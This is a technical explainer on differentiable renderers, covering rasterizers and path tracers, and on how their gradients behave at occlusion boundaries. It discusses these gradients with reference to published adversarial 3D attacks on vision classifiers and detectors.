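# Differentiable renderers and their gradients in adversarial 3D optimization

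## What a renderer computes and what an attack asks of its gradient

Rendering computes a two-dimensional image from a description of a three-dimensional scene. A differentiable renderer also computes derivatives, which measure how much the image, or a score computed from it, would change if some quantity in the scene changed slightly. Graphics researchers developed these programs largely to adjust a virtual scene until its rendered image matches a photograph. In an adversarial 3D attack, someone adjusts an object's shape, surface pattern, position or lighting until a vision model gives the wrong output for the rendered image, such as classifying a turtle as a rifle or failing to detect a car. The derivatives give the attacker the direction of each adjustment.

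Most differentiable renderers for meshes are either rasterizers or path tracers. Rasterizers such as Neural Mesh Renderer, Soft Rasterizer, PyTorch3D and nvdiffrast are fast, but they simplify light and approximate part of the derivative. Path tracers such as redner and Mitsuba simulate light much more fully and can estimate the derivative properly, but they are slower and noisier. Whether an attacker benefits from using a path tracer depends on what the attack needs from a renderer.

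### From scene to image

*Differentiable Rendering*, a survey by Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), sorts a renderer's inputs into four groups: shape, material, camera and lighting. Shape usually means a mesh, which is a list of points in space (vertices) and the triangles that join them. Material covers how the surface reflects light, and for most objects it includes a texture, a flat image that wraps around the mesh and supplies its colour. Changing an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation, moves all its vertices at once. A rigid pose takes only six numbers, while a texture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colour channels takes more than three million. Let $\theta$ be the input numbers the attacker may change.

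A rasterizer projects every triangle onto the pixel grid, finds the triangles that cover a given pixel, and keeps the one nearest the camera. It then takes a weighted average of the materials and surface directions stored at that triangle's three corners, and uses the result in a formula for how the surface reflects light. Kato and colleagues point out that a program can exactly differentiate every step after the choice of triangle. The choice itself can't be differentiated in this way because it returns a triangle's index number, which cannot change by a small amount.

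A path tracer starts from the physics instead. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, start from the governing law, the rendering equation. In slightly simplified symbols it reads

$$L_{\text{out}}(x,\omega) = L_{\text{emit}}(x,\omega) + \int_{S} \rho(x,\omega',\omega)\, L_{\text{in}}(x,\omega')\, d\omega'$$

The light leaving a surface point equals the light the point emits plus the part of the arriving light that the surface scatters in the outgoing direction. $L_{\text{out}}$ is the radiance, the precise measure of light here, leaving point $x$ in direction $\omega$. $L_{\text{emit}}$ is the part that $x$ emits, which is zero unless $x$ is on a lamp. The integral covers the sphere $S$ of all directions $\omega'$ from which light can arrive, and $d\omega'$ is the size of a small patch of that sphere. $L_{\text{in}}$ is the light arriving from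 $\omega'$, and $\rho$ is how strongly the surface scatters that light towards $\omega$, adjusted for the angle at which it strikes.

The equation is hard to solve because of $L_{\text{in}}$. Light arriving at $x$ has left some other surface, where the same equation holds, so the brightness of each point depends on the rest of the scene. *The Light Transport Equation*, a section of *Physically Based Rendering*, a standard textbook, gives the example of a brightly lit red object, which tints the things around it. No formula solves the equation except in very simple scenes, so a path tracer estimates the solution by sampling. *Integrators*, a page of the manual for the renderer Mitsuba, describes the procedure. The program casts a ray from the camera through a pixel, finds the first surface the ray meets, picks a new direction there and repeats. At every surface it also tries to connect the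 path to a lamp, which fails if something is in the way. The pixel's value is the average over many such paths.

A rasterizer normally replaces the integral with a sum over a few listed lamps and does not check whether anything stands between each lamp and $x$, so it produces no shadows. Because the sum includes only the lamps, it also leaves out light that bounces from one object to another.

### The chain rule of an attack

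Write $R$ for the renderer, $I = R(\theta)$ for the image, $f$ for the victim network, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss, a number that falls as the network's answer approaches the error the attacker wants. The attack is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(f(R(\theta)))$$

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, set up an early attack of this form. Their loss was the probability that the network assigned to the object's true class, and they changed the scene step by step to push it down. Each step needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the scene, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

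$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dI}\cdot\frac{dI}{d\theta}$$

Backpropagation through the victim network gives $d\mathcal{L}/dI$, which has one number per pixel and colour channel. The number is positive where brightening would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. The renderer supplies $dI/d\theta$, the response of every pixel to every scene parameter. For the 448-by-448 images in that experiment, $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ holds about 600,000 numbers, and $dI/d\theta$ holds that many for each parameter in $\theta$. A practical renderer avoids writing out $dI/d\theta$ by taking $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ as input and returning only the product.

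The multiplication helps explain why some parameters are easier to attack than others. With a cap on how far any pixel could change, Zeng, Liu and colleagues fooled the classifier AlexNet in 89% of attempts and ResNet-34 in 88% by altering surface normals, the direction that each visible point of the surface faces. Altering the illumination worked in 30% and 14% of attempts on the same classifiers, and altering the material in 19% and 3%. Each normal affects only a small patch of the image, so an attacker can follow the network's gradient almost pixel by pixel. A lamp changes many pixels together, some in the direction the attacker wants and some against it.

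A chain can also leave something out. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, print the update rule from *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, a 2019 attack on mesh vertices. With the loss written as $\mathcal{L}$, the rule is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V - \gamma\left(\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dI}\cdot\frac{dI}{dN}\cdot\frac{dN}{dV}\right)$$

Here $V$ holds the vertex positions, $N$ holds the face normals, and $\gamma$ is the step size. This product accounts only for the change in shading when a moving vertex tilts a face. Moving the vertex also moves the face's outline, but the product omits that effect, which belongs to the boundary term of the derivative.

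### Access to the network and access to the renderer

Security researchers call access to a system white-box when the attacker knows its internals, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A 3D attack involves both a network and a renderer, and each needs its own label. The attacker can get $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ exactly from a white-box network, but for a black-box network must estimate it or take it from a substitute network. For the purposes of the chain rule, a renderer is white-box if it returns $dI/d\theta$ and black-box if it returns only images.

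A renderer can be called a black box even when its source code is public. Blender is an open-source 3D package, but Zeng, Liu and colleagues could not backpropagate through it. Instead, they nudged each parameter up and down, rendered both scenes and estimated the gradient from the difference in loss. This zero-order estimate uses only loss values, so it needs neither factor of the chain rule and also works when the network is a black box.

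Attackers facing a black-box renderer can also build the adversarial object in a differentiable one and hope that the effect transfers. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) did this against agents that answer questions about a simulated environment. The altered scenes were less effective when exported to the agents' original renderer, whose settings the researchers did not know. *UNDREAM* (2025) describes a choice between realistic simulators without gradients and differentiable renderers with restricted scenes. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks, places the game engine Unreal in the first group. Some attackers now use both kinds together. In *Tex3D* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, the physics simulator MuJoCo passes the object's pose, the camera and the lighting to the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast at every step. The attack computes the texture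 gradient in nvdiffrast and then applies the new texture to the object in MuJoCo.

### Averaging over views and lights

An object that fools a network from one angle may fail from another. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with expectation over transformation, which minimizes the average loss over random draws $t$ of viewpoint, light and background, plus a penalty on visible change: $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_t[\mathcal{L}(f(R(\theta,t)))]$ is the loss term. Each step averaged the gradients from 40 rendered views. Because new poses were slow to compute, as few as eight of these views were new and the rest were reused. Across 200 adversarial textures in simulation, the network gave the attacker's chosen class in 83% of random views on average, and a 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Averaging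 reduces the variation between single views, but it cannot remove an error that all the views share, such as missing shadows when the renderer never casts them.

### A wrong image and a wrong gradient

A renderer can therefore be wrong in two ways that matter to an attacker. Its image can be wrong because it omits some light transport, or its gradient can be wrong for the image it produces. Either error can occur without the other.

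In a simple example, a textured car stands under a street lamp, and the paint and road each reflect half of the light reaching them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lamp contributes 0.8 and the night sky 0.2. A lit point then has brightness 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, and a point in shadow, lit only by the sky, has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Suppose the attacker repaints a car door, and the wing mirror shades one spot on it. A rasterizer without shadows gives that spot 0.5 where a photograph would show 0.1. The gradient is still exact for the rasterized image. If the paint's reflectance rises by 0.01, the rasterized pixel rises by 0.01, as the derivative predicts. On the real door, the same repainting has a fifth of the effect. Athalye and colleagues relied on the gradient being exact for the rendered image. With pose and light fixed, every pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels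 plus a constant, $Mx + b$, and its derivative with respect to the texture $x$ is the matrix $M$.

Suppose the attacker moves the car instead, and a path tracer renders the scene. The edge of the car's shadow cuts a road pixel in half. The lit road has a brightness of 0.5 and the shaded road 0.1, so the path tracer correctly gives the pixel a value of 0.3. If the car moves so that the shadow advances by a tenth of a pixel, the value drops to 0.26, so the true derivative is −0.4 per pixel of shadow movement. A program that only differentiates the brightness at each sampled point incorrectly returns zero, because the brightness on each side of the shadow's edge stays the same while the edge moves.

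Mitsuba's manual, for example, warns that `prb`, one of its path-tracing algorithms, returns "incorrect/biased gradients" for vertex positions, even though its images include shadows and reflections. Mitsuba's *Shape optimization* tutorial omits the shadow part of the gradient to save computation. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) makes three fixes to Mitsuba's derivative estimator, none of which changes the rendered images.

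An attacker can detect a gradient error using only the renderer, by changing a parameter slightly, rendering again and comparing the change in the image with the gradient. Mitsuba's tutorial *Projective sampling integrators* does this for a single rotation with about 4.3 billion samples. This kind of check can't detect errors in the image itself, which show up only when the image is compared with another renderer's output or a photograph.

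Gradient errors and image errors also have different consequences. A bad gradient slows or misdirects the search, but it doesn't invalidate a rendered image that fools the network. The search can also succeed with inaccurate gradients. In their attacks through the differentiable renderer, Zeng, Liu and colleagues kept only the sign of each gradient component, so errors in magnitude had no effect, whereas a false zero or a flipped sign would. An image error doesn't hinder the search, but the resulting object may work only in that renderer. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attempts a partial remedy for vehicles. It uses a differentiable renderer to draw the car with the adversarial texture and a physically based one to draw it with its original paint under realistic light, then combines the results with masks.

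### What published attacks change

Most published attacks change texture. *RenderBender* (2025), the IJCAI version of the survey, covers 28 works and classes 24 as attacks. It counts 15 that alter texture, seven geometry, five pose, two illumination and one the sensor; some alter more than one. These figures are rough because the 24 include a review article and two general papers on adversarial machine learning from 2016, but texture would still lead without them. Texture is also the parameter for which a simple rasterizer has an exact gradient. The survey attributes the neglect of lighting to a lack of tools that control light realistically across a whole scene.

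The survey names renderers but does not count how often each is used. An attack on meshes and one on vehicle paintwork use Neural Mesh Renderer, and several others use neural radiance fields, which learn a scene from photographs without an explicit mesh. For testing, researchers switch to Blender, Unity, Unreal Engine or the driving simulator CARLA, none of which returns gradients. The survey wrongly lists Zeng, Liu and colleagues as users of PyTorch3D. Their differentiable renderer was a network layer from a 2017 paper on material editing. It took surface normals, light and material as inputs and could not rotate or shift an object, so they had to attack pose through Blender.

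## Why gradients fail at occlusion boundaries

When the car's shadow moved across a road pixel, a program that differentiated only the brightness at each sampled point returned a gradient of zero instead of −0.4. The same error occurs at every moving occlusion boundary, a line where the view switches from one surface to another.

### One pixel with an edge in it

Take a pixel of width 1 and height 1. A bright surface with colour 1 covers it from the left side up to position $p = 0.3$, and a background with colour 0.2 fills the rest. The pixel's value is the average colour:

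$$I(p) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p$$

At $p = 0.3$ this gives $I = 0.44$. The derivative $dI/dp$ is 0.8, the difference between the two colours, so moving the edge right by 0.01 brightens the pixel by 0.008.

A sampling renderer instead averages the colours at a set of points. Of ten evenly spaced samples at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, three fall on the bright surface and seven on the background. Their average is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.44, which is exactly right.

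Automatic differentiation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule to each arithmetic operation in the rendering. For each sample, the renderer compared the sample's position with $p$ and returned either 1 or 0.2. Both values are constants, so all ten derivatives are zero, and so is their average.

Suppose we move the edge and render again. While $p$ stays between 0.25 and 0.35, no sample changes colour and the pixel stays at 0.44. When $p$ passes 0.35, a fourth sample lands on the bright surface and the pixel jumps to 0.52. The sampled pixel value is a step function of $p$ that rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 the edge moves, an overall slope of 0.8. But the function is flat between jumps, so automatic differentiation returns zero. A million samples would make the jumps tiny, but the derivative between them would still be zero. The error is therefore a bias in the gradient, which averaging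 can't remove.

The gradient depends on whether averaging or differentiation comes first. Averaging the colour over the pixel and then differentiating gives 0.8, while differentiating at each point and then averaging gives 0. The two orders give the same result when every point's colour changes smoothly with $p$, but here the colour jumps. Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, call this problem a mathematical artifact of sampling that is absent from the continuous theory. They report that it makes gradients wrong enough for even basic optimizations to fail.

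Kato and colleagues give an example for rasterizers with one white triangle and two black ones. The colour of a pixel inside the white triangle is a weighted average of that triangle's three corner colours. All three are white and the weights add up to 1, so the pixel stays white under any small movement, and its derivative is zero for every vertex in the scene. But moving one corner far enough turns the pixel black. If the rasterizer takes one sample per pixel, its image changes in jumps. Zero is then the correct derivative almost everywhere, though an attacker can't use it to decide how to move the vertices.

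### The interior term and the boundary term

In a real image, colours vary within each region and edges run at any angle. Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, the doctoral thesis behind the path tracer redner, derives the gradient for this general case. The pixel's value is

$$I = \iint k(x,y)\,L(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

where $L(x,y)$ is the radiance arriving at image position $(x,y)$. The pixel filter $k$ is a weight that sets how much each position counts towards this pixel. In the example above, $k$ is 1 inside the pixel and 0 outside. Write $f$ for the product $kL$.

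On a triangle mesh, $f$ jumps only at triangle edges, provided that no triangle cuts through another. An edge whose endpoints appear in the image at $a$ and $b$ lies on the line $\alpha(x,y) = 0$, where

$$\alpha(x,y) = (b_x - a_x)(y - a_y) - (b_y - a_y)(x - a_x)$$

This function is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. Let $H$ be the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The colours around the edge are then

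$$f = H(\alpha)\,f_u + H(-\alpha)\,f_l$$

with $f_u$ the colour on the positive side and $f_l$ the colour on the negative side. Li writes the whole image as a sum of terms $H(\alpha_i)f_i$. Each $f_i$ can contain further step functions, which confine a triangle to its three sides or remove whatever a nearer surface hides.

The product rule gives the derivative of one such term with respect to a scene parameter $\theta$:

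$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\iint H(\alpha_i)\,f_i\,dx\,dy = \iint H(\alpha_i)\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial\theta}\,dx\,dy + \iint \delta(\alpha_i)\,\frac{\partial\alpha_i}{\partial\theta}\,f_i\,dx\,dy$$

The integral containing $\partial f_i/\partial\theta$ is the interior term. It measures how the colour changes within a region while the region's edges stay still. The integral containing $\delta$ is the boundary term, the effect of the edges moving. The Dirac delta $\delta$ is the derivative of the step function: it is zero except where $\alpha_i = 0$, and there it forms an infinitely tall, infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Because of the spike, the integral over the pixel's area reduces to an integral along the edge:

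$$\iint \delta(\alpha_i)\,\frac{\partial\alpha_i}{\partial\theta}\,f_i\,dx\,dy = \int_{\alpha_i=0} \frac{\partial\alpha_i/\partial\theta}{\lVert\nabla_{x,y}\,\alpha_i\rVert}\,f_i\,d\sigma$$

Here $d\sigma$ is a short length of edge, and $\lVert\nabla_{x,y}\,\alpha_i\rVert$ is how steeply $\alpha_i$ changes as one crosses it. The fraction is the speed $v$ at which the edge moves at right angles to itself for each unit of $\theta$, counted as positive when the region grows. When one side of an edge grows, the other shrinks by the same amount, so together they give

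$$\text{boundary term} = \int_{\text{edge}} v\,(f_u - f_l)\,d\sigma$$

An edge has length but no area, so a random point in the pixel has zero probability of landing on it. Ordinary samples therefore estimate only the interior term. A renderer has to handle the boundary term separately, for example by edge sampling, which puts extra samples on the edges.

In the one-pixel example, the edge runs from $a = (0.3, 0)$ to $b = (0.3, 1)$, so $\alpha = 0.3 - x$, which is positive on the bright side. Moving the whole edge to the right gives $v = 1$. The colour difference is 0.8 and the edge has length 1, so the boundary term is 0.8. The interior term is zero because neither colour depends on $p$.

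The formula also gives a separate derivative for each vertex. If only the bottom endpoint moves right, the edge pivots about the top endpoint, and its speed falls from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top. The integral is then 0.4. Applying the chain rule through the projection from scene to image converts these endpoint derivatives into derivatives with respect to pose or camera position.

The size of the boundary term depends on the contrast across the edge. With a background of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the derivative in the example would be only 0.1. Zeng and colleagues explain in their survey that only movement at right angles to the edge counts, so an edge that slides along its own length contributes nothing. Li adds that edges inside a smoothly shaded surface drop out because the colours on their two sides match. Edges hidden behind a nearer surface drop out too. The remaining edges are mainly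 silhouettes, the outlines of objects against whatever lies behind them.

### Edges that block light

Silhouettes also matter where the camera can't see them directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a point on the ground from which an object partly hides a lamp. Seen from that point, the object's silhouette separates the visible part of the lamp from the hidden part. Sliding the object sideways uncovers more of the lamp and brightens the ground. In most directions, though, the incoming light does not change, because the lamp is either visible both before and after the move or hidden both times. The derivative therefore comes mostly from the boundary term rather than the interior term.

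Li handles this case with a plane in place of the line. For a ground point $x$, a point $m$ on the lamp, and a blocking edge with ends $v_0$ and $v_1$, the edge function is

$$\alpha(x,m) = (m - x)\cdot\big((v_0 - x)\times(v_1 - x)\big)$$

It is zero when $m$ lies in the plane through $x$ and the edge, and it changes sign as $m$ crosses that plane. The formula depends on all four points, so moving the blocking object, the ground or the lamp can shift a shadow. The same reasoning applies to outlines the camera sees in a reflection.

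A rasterizer that casts no shadows produces images without these indirect boundaries, so its boundary term covers only directly visible outlines.

### Which parameters need which term

A parameter's gradient needs the boundary term if changing the parameter moves an edge. In the one-pixel example, suppose the attacker changes only the bright surface's colour $c$, so the edge doesn't move. Then $I = 0.3c + 0.14$, and the correct derivative is 0.3. Automatic differentiation with the ten samples also gives 0.3, because the three samples on the surface each have a derivative of 1 and the seven on the background each have a derivative of 0.

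The same test sorts the parameters that attackers usually change:

| Parameter | What changes inside visible regions | Which edges move |
|---|---|---|
| Surface colour (texture) | How much light each point reflects | None |
| Light brightness and colour | How much light each point receives | None |
| Roughness and most other material settings | How each point spreads the light it reflects | None |
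| Light position | The angle and strength of the light at each point | Edges of shadows |
| Vertex positions | The tilt of each face, and which part of the texture a pixel shows | Outlines, shadows and reflections of the object |
| Object pose | The angle of every face to the light, and which part of the texture a pixel shows | Outlines, shadows and reflections of the object |
| Camera pose | Which surface point each pixel shows | Outlines of everything in view |

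Renderers usually blend neighbouring texture pixels, so the colour at the edge of a stripe painted on a car changes quickly but without a jump. The interior term therefore captures the change as the stripe moves with the car. Refractive index is an exception among material settings, because changing it bends the light differently and shifts everything seen through the glass, including outlines. According to Mitsuba's manual, `prb` can't optimize the refractive index of a glass vase, because that method leaves the choice of ray directions out of the derivative.

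Moving a lamp is harder to classify. In a rasterizer without shadows, the lamp's position appears only in a smooth shading formula, so the interior term is complete. With shadows, the interior term is no longer complete, and Zhang and colleagues show a rotated lamp whose boundary term is large. A lamp with visible size also has its own outline, which counts as a moving edge if the renderer samples directions. The renderer can instead sample points that move with each surface, as Zeng and colleagues explain in their survey. The lamp's outline then drops out of the boundary term, but the shadow edges remain. The total derivative is the same either way, so the division between the two terms depends partly on the sampling method.

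### Why a rasterizer's texture gradient is exact

With pose and light fixed, a simple rendering is a linear function of the texture, $Mx + b$, as Athalye and colleagues noted. The entries of $M$ follow from the shading formula in Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. Their renderer assumes Lambertian surfaces, which reflect light equally in all directions, and counts only light that arrives directly from distant sources. A pixel's colour is then a product:

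$$I = \rho\,F, \qquad F = \int_S u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot n,\,0)\,d\omega$$

The albedo $\rho$ is the surface's own colour, $u(\omega)$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega$, and $n$ is the surface normal. The term $\max(\omega\cdot n, 0)$ weakens light that strikes at a slant and removes light from behind the surface. The shading $F$ doesn't depend on $\rho$, so $\partial I/\partial\rho$ is $F$.

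Suppose $F = 0.6$ at some pixel, and the renderer blends two texture pixels there with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The corresponding entries of $M$ are the derivatives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Raising the first texture pixel by 0.1 raises the image pixel by exactly 0.042, and a change of any other size has a proportional effect. The texture gradient has no bias or variance. The attack as a whole is still nonlinear because the victim network is nonlinear.

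The image is also linear in the lighting. Liu and colleagues describe the light with 49 coefficients per colour channel. Each coefficient is the strength of one smooth pattern over the sphere of directions, and $F$ is a weighted sum of the coefficients. The lighting gradient is therefore just as exact for an image without shadows.

Light that bounces between surfaces makes the rendered image a nonlinear function of the texture. If two facing walls share the albedo $\rho$, light that reflects off both carries a factor of $\rho^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\rho$ is $2\rho$ times a constant, so the gradient depends on the current texture. Changing the texture moves no edges, so a path tracer can still estimate this gradient from the interior term alone.

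A software default can remove even this easy gradient. According to Mitsuba 3's *Release notes* (2026), version 3.9.0 keeps textures from ordinary image files in 8-bit precision and can't differentiate them in that format. An attacker who starts from a JPEG or PNG file has to request a higher-precision format.

### How shape attacks get a gradient from shading

Moving a vertex needs both terms, yet shape attacks can work with the interior term alone. The update rule of Liu and colleagues, which ignores moving outlines, relies on the change in shading as faces tilt. For a face with unit normal $n$ and a corner at $v$, the factor $dN/dV$ in that rule is

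$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h\,n^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge of the triangle. (Liu and colleagues describe $h$ as pointing the other way, which would reverse the sign.) The factor $n^{\mathsf T}$ picks out the part of the movement along the normal, since sliding a corner within the plane of its face doesn't tilt the face. Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert^2$ makes small triangles more sensitive.

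For example, if light strikes a 10 cm high triangle at 45 degrees, its shading factor is cos 45° ≈ 0.71. Pulling one corner out by 1 cm tilts the face by about 5.7 degrees, which changes the factor to about 0.77 if the face turns towards the light or 0.63 if it turns away. On a triangle 1 m high, the same pull changes the factor by only about 0.007. An attacker with a fine mesh can therefore change an object's shading substantially with very small movements. Liu and colleagues first subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices, to have more points to move. In one of their examples, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 99% confidence to "slug" with 91% confidence.

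For a vertex in the middle of a visible surface, the shading gradient is nearly complete, provided the renderer casts no shadows. No silhouette passes through the vertex, so moving it slightly hides and reveals almost nothing. Liu and colleagues give each face a single normal, so the edges between faces are also boundaries where brightness changes abruptly, but the change is small on a fine, gently curved mesh. Most of an object's visible vertices are usually away from its outline, which helps explain why an attack can succeed without the boundary term.

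Omitting the boundary term can reverse the gradient's sign at the outline. In the earlier pixel, a bright surface covers 0.3 of the width. If moving the vertex by one unit shifts the edge right by one unit and also dims the surface by 0.5, the interior term is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 and the boundary term is 0.8, so the true derivative is 0.65. A program that computes only the interior term returns −0.15, so an attacker who wants a brighter pixel moves the vertex the wrong way.

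The shading gradient also depends on the lighting. Tilting a face slightly barely changes its brightness if the light strikes it head-on, and doesn't change it at all if the renderer applies no lighting, as in Kato and colleagues' example with the white and black triangles.

Pose attacks get less gradient from the interior term. Rotating an object changes its shading because its faces turn relative to the light. But when a plain cube slides sideways under a distant lamp, its faces keep the same angle to the light and the same brightness, so the image changes only at the moving edges and the interior term is zero. A patterned object still provides an interior gradient as it slides, because different parts of the pattern pass under each pixel.

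In a path tracer, the interior term for moving geometry also includes the change in light a surface receives as it moves to a brighter or darker part of the scene. Worchel, Finnendahl and Alexa (2025), in *Radiative Backpropagation with Non-Static Geometry*, found that the `prb` family of methods in Mitsuba 3.6.4 omitted this effect. They moved a plain slab away from the camera while a second slab, glowing unevenly, lit it from below. The image changed between renders at slightly different positions, but every `prb` method returned a derivative of zero, including `prb_projective`, which is meant for optimizing geometry. The methods treated the ray from the slab to the next surface as fixed even though its starting point was moving.

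Mitsuba 3 corrected this in version 3.7.0, released in August 2025. Shape and pose experiments that used these methods in earlier versions may therefore also have had a biased interior term. Plain `prb` still lacks the boundary term.

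## How Neural Mesh Renderer and nvdiffrast compute gradients from a sharp image

Neural Mesh Renderer and nvdiffrast both start from an ordinary rasterized image, in which each pixel takes its colour from the surface at the pixel's centre. Such an image changes abruptly as vertices move, so both programs need a substitute for the boundary term. Neural Mesh Renderer does not alter the image, but uses an artificial slope in the backward pass, the stage that turns $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ into derivatives for the scene. nvdiffrast slightly blends the pixels along outlines and differentiates the blending.

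Neural Mesh Renderer and nvdiffrast both descend from OpenDR, which Loper and Black published in 2014. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenDR detected abrupt changes in the finished image and approximated the derivatives there with image filters.

### Neural Mesh Renderer's ramp

Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) designed the renderer in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* to be used inside a neural network, so that the network could be trained to reconstruct shapes from single images. The renderer uses a standard forward pass. In the backward pass, it considers one pixel and one coordinate of one vertex at a time, holding everything else fixed.

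In the pixel from the previous section, a vertical edge at 0.3 of the pixel's width separates a bright surface of colour 1, on the left, from a background of colour 0.2. Here the bright surface is a triangle, and the edge is its long right side. The pixel sits halfway up that side, and the triangle's third corner lies far to the left, level with the pixel. The pixel's centre, at 0.5, lies on the background, so the sharp image shows 0.2 there instead of the area average of 0.44.

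Suppose the triangle's top right corner moves to the right. The edge pivots about the bottom corner, so at the pixel's height it moves half as far as the corner does. Once the corner has moved 0.4, the edge has moved 0.2 and reaches the pixel's centre, and the pixel jumps from 0.2 to 1. Kato, Ushiku and Harada replace this jump with a straight ramp from the present colour to the new one:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} = \frac{\delta^I}{\delta^x} = \frac{I(x_1) - I(x_0)}{x_1 - x_0} = \frac{1 - 0.2}{0.4} = 2$$

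Here $x_0$ is the corner's current position and $x_1$ is its position when the edge reaches the pixel's centre. The bottom corner also gets a slope of 2, so the computed derivative for moving the whole edge right is 4. The renderer uses the ramp only in the backward pass. Drawing it would spread the triangle's colour outside the triangle.

The ramp rises on one side only. Moving the corner right eventually brightens the pixel, but moving it left does nothing, since the pixel already shows the background. To choose between the slope and zero, the renderer uses the incoming loss signal $g = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial I$ for that pixel:

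$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_0} = \begin{cases} \delta^I/\delta^x & \text{if } g\,\delta^I < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } g\,\delta^I \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

If $g$ is negative, brightening the pixel would lower the loss. Moving the edge over the pixel would brighten it, so the slope applies. If $g$ is positive, darkening the pixel would lower the loss, but moving this edge can't darken it, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero if moving the vertex along that axis can't bring the triangle over the pixel. The same procedure with the axes swapped gives the vertical derivative.

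A pixel inside the triangle may become uncovered whether the vertex moves left or right. The renderer then computes a slope for each direction, applies the sign rule to each, and adds the two. For example, suppose a pixel's colour would drop from 1 to 0.2 if the vertex moved 0.5 to the left or 2 to the right. The slopes are −0.8/−0.5 = 1.6 and −0.8/2 = −0.4, and their sum is 1.2. If darkening the pixel would lower the loss, gradient descent moves the vertex left, the shorter distance to uncover the pixel.

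### Why this gradient is biased

The true derivative of the pixel's area average is 0.8, but the ramp gives 4. The size of the error depends on where the edge lies within the pixel. When the edge is at distance $d$ from the pixel's centre, the ramp's slope is $0.8/d$, while the true derivative is 0.8 wherever the edge lies within the pixel. Since $d$ is at most 0.5, a nonzero slope is at least twice the true derivative, and at $d = 0.01$ the slope is 80.

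The ramp also reaches pixels that the edge doesn't touch. The centre of the next pixel to the right is 1.2 away from the edge, so that pixel can contribute a slope of 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67, where the true derivative is zero. These long ramps show what would happen if the edge moved a long way, which probably helps when a shape starts far from its target. But an attacker who takes small steps gets a gradient that adds the effects of the step to effects that would appear only after the edge had moved several pixels.

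The sign rule adds another bias, and averaging over views doesn't remove it. Suppose the pixel looks the same in two views, but $g$ is −1 in one and +1 in the other. The true contributions to the loss gradient are −0.8 and +0.8, which average to zero. Neural Mesh Renderer returns −4 and 0, which average to −2. Its output changes with the loss, so strictly speaking it isn't a derivative of the image.

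The formula also assumes that the colour a face gives to a pixel doesn't depend on the vertex positions, so it has no term for the change in colour when a texture moves across the pixel. *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that some pixels have no gradient towards a given triangle, because the calculation moves each vertex only horizontally or vertically. It also warns that the mismatch between the forward and backward passes can make optimization unpredictable.

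Still, the gradient is good enough for some tasks. Kato, Ushiku and Harada trained a network to deform a sphere of 642 vertices until its outlines matched those of objects in 13 categories. The average overlap between reconstructed and true volumes was 0.60, compared with 0.57 for an earlier method that built shapes from small cubes. In a test much closer to an attack, they passed gradients from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, back through the renderer and changed a 3D rabbit's vertices and textures to make one of the classifier's layers respond more strongly. After 1,000 steps, a nose and eyes had appeared on the rabbit's face. But the texture changed along with the shape, so we can't tell from this test how much the vertex gradient contributed.

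### Hidden triangles and depth

A triangle that lies completely behind another surface gets no gradient. The forward pass doesn't draw it, and the backward pass returns zero whenever a surface that doesn't contain the moving vertex would hide the point where the edge meets the pixel.

The calculation also gives no gradient for the effect of one surface coming in front of another. Liu, Li and colleagues note that depth gets no gradient because the calculation works only with positions on the image plane. A car's distance from the camera does still get a gradient through the positions of its projected vertices, because moving the car closer enlarges its outline and the projection from scene to image is differentiable.

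In *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, which introduced nvdiffrast, Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) argue that a hidden triangle should have zero gradient because it has no effect on the image. Liu, Li and colleagues want a nonzero gradient because fitting a pose may require a large rotation that brings hidden faces into view. Zero is the correct derivative for a small movement, but it gives an attacker no information about whether the back of the object might fool the network better than the front.

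### Textures and lights that attacks inherit

Neural Mesh Renderer gives each face its own block of colours, $s \times s \times s$ in size, instead of wrapping one flat image around the object. A point's three weights relative to the triangle's corners are its coordinates in the block. Kato, Ushiku and Harada set $s$ to 4 in their editing experiments, which allows at most 64 colours per face.

The detail of an adversarial pattern therefore depends on how finely the mesh is divided. A flat car door made of two large triangles gets at most 128 colours at that setting, while a finely modelled wheel gets thousands. Neighbouring faces also have separate blocks, so nothing in the renderer keeps the pattern continuous from one face to the next.

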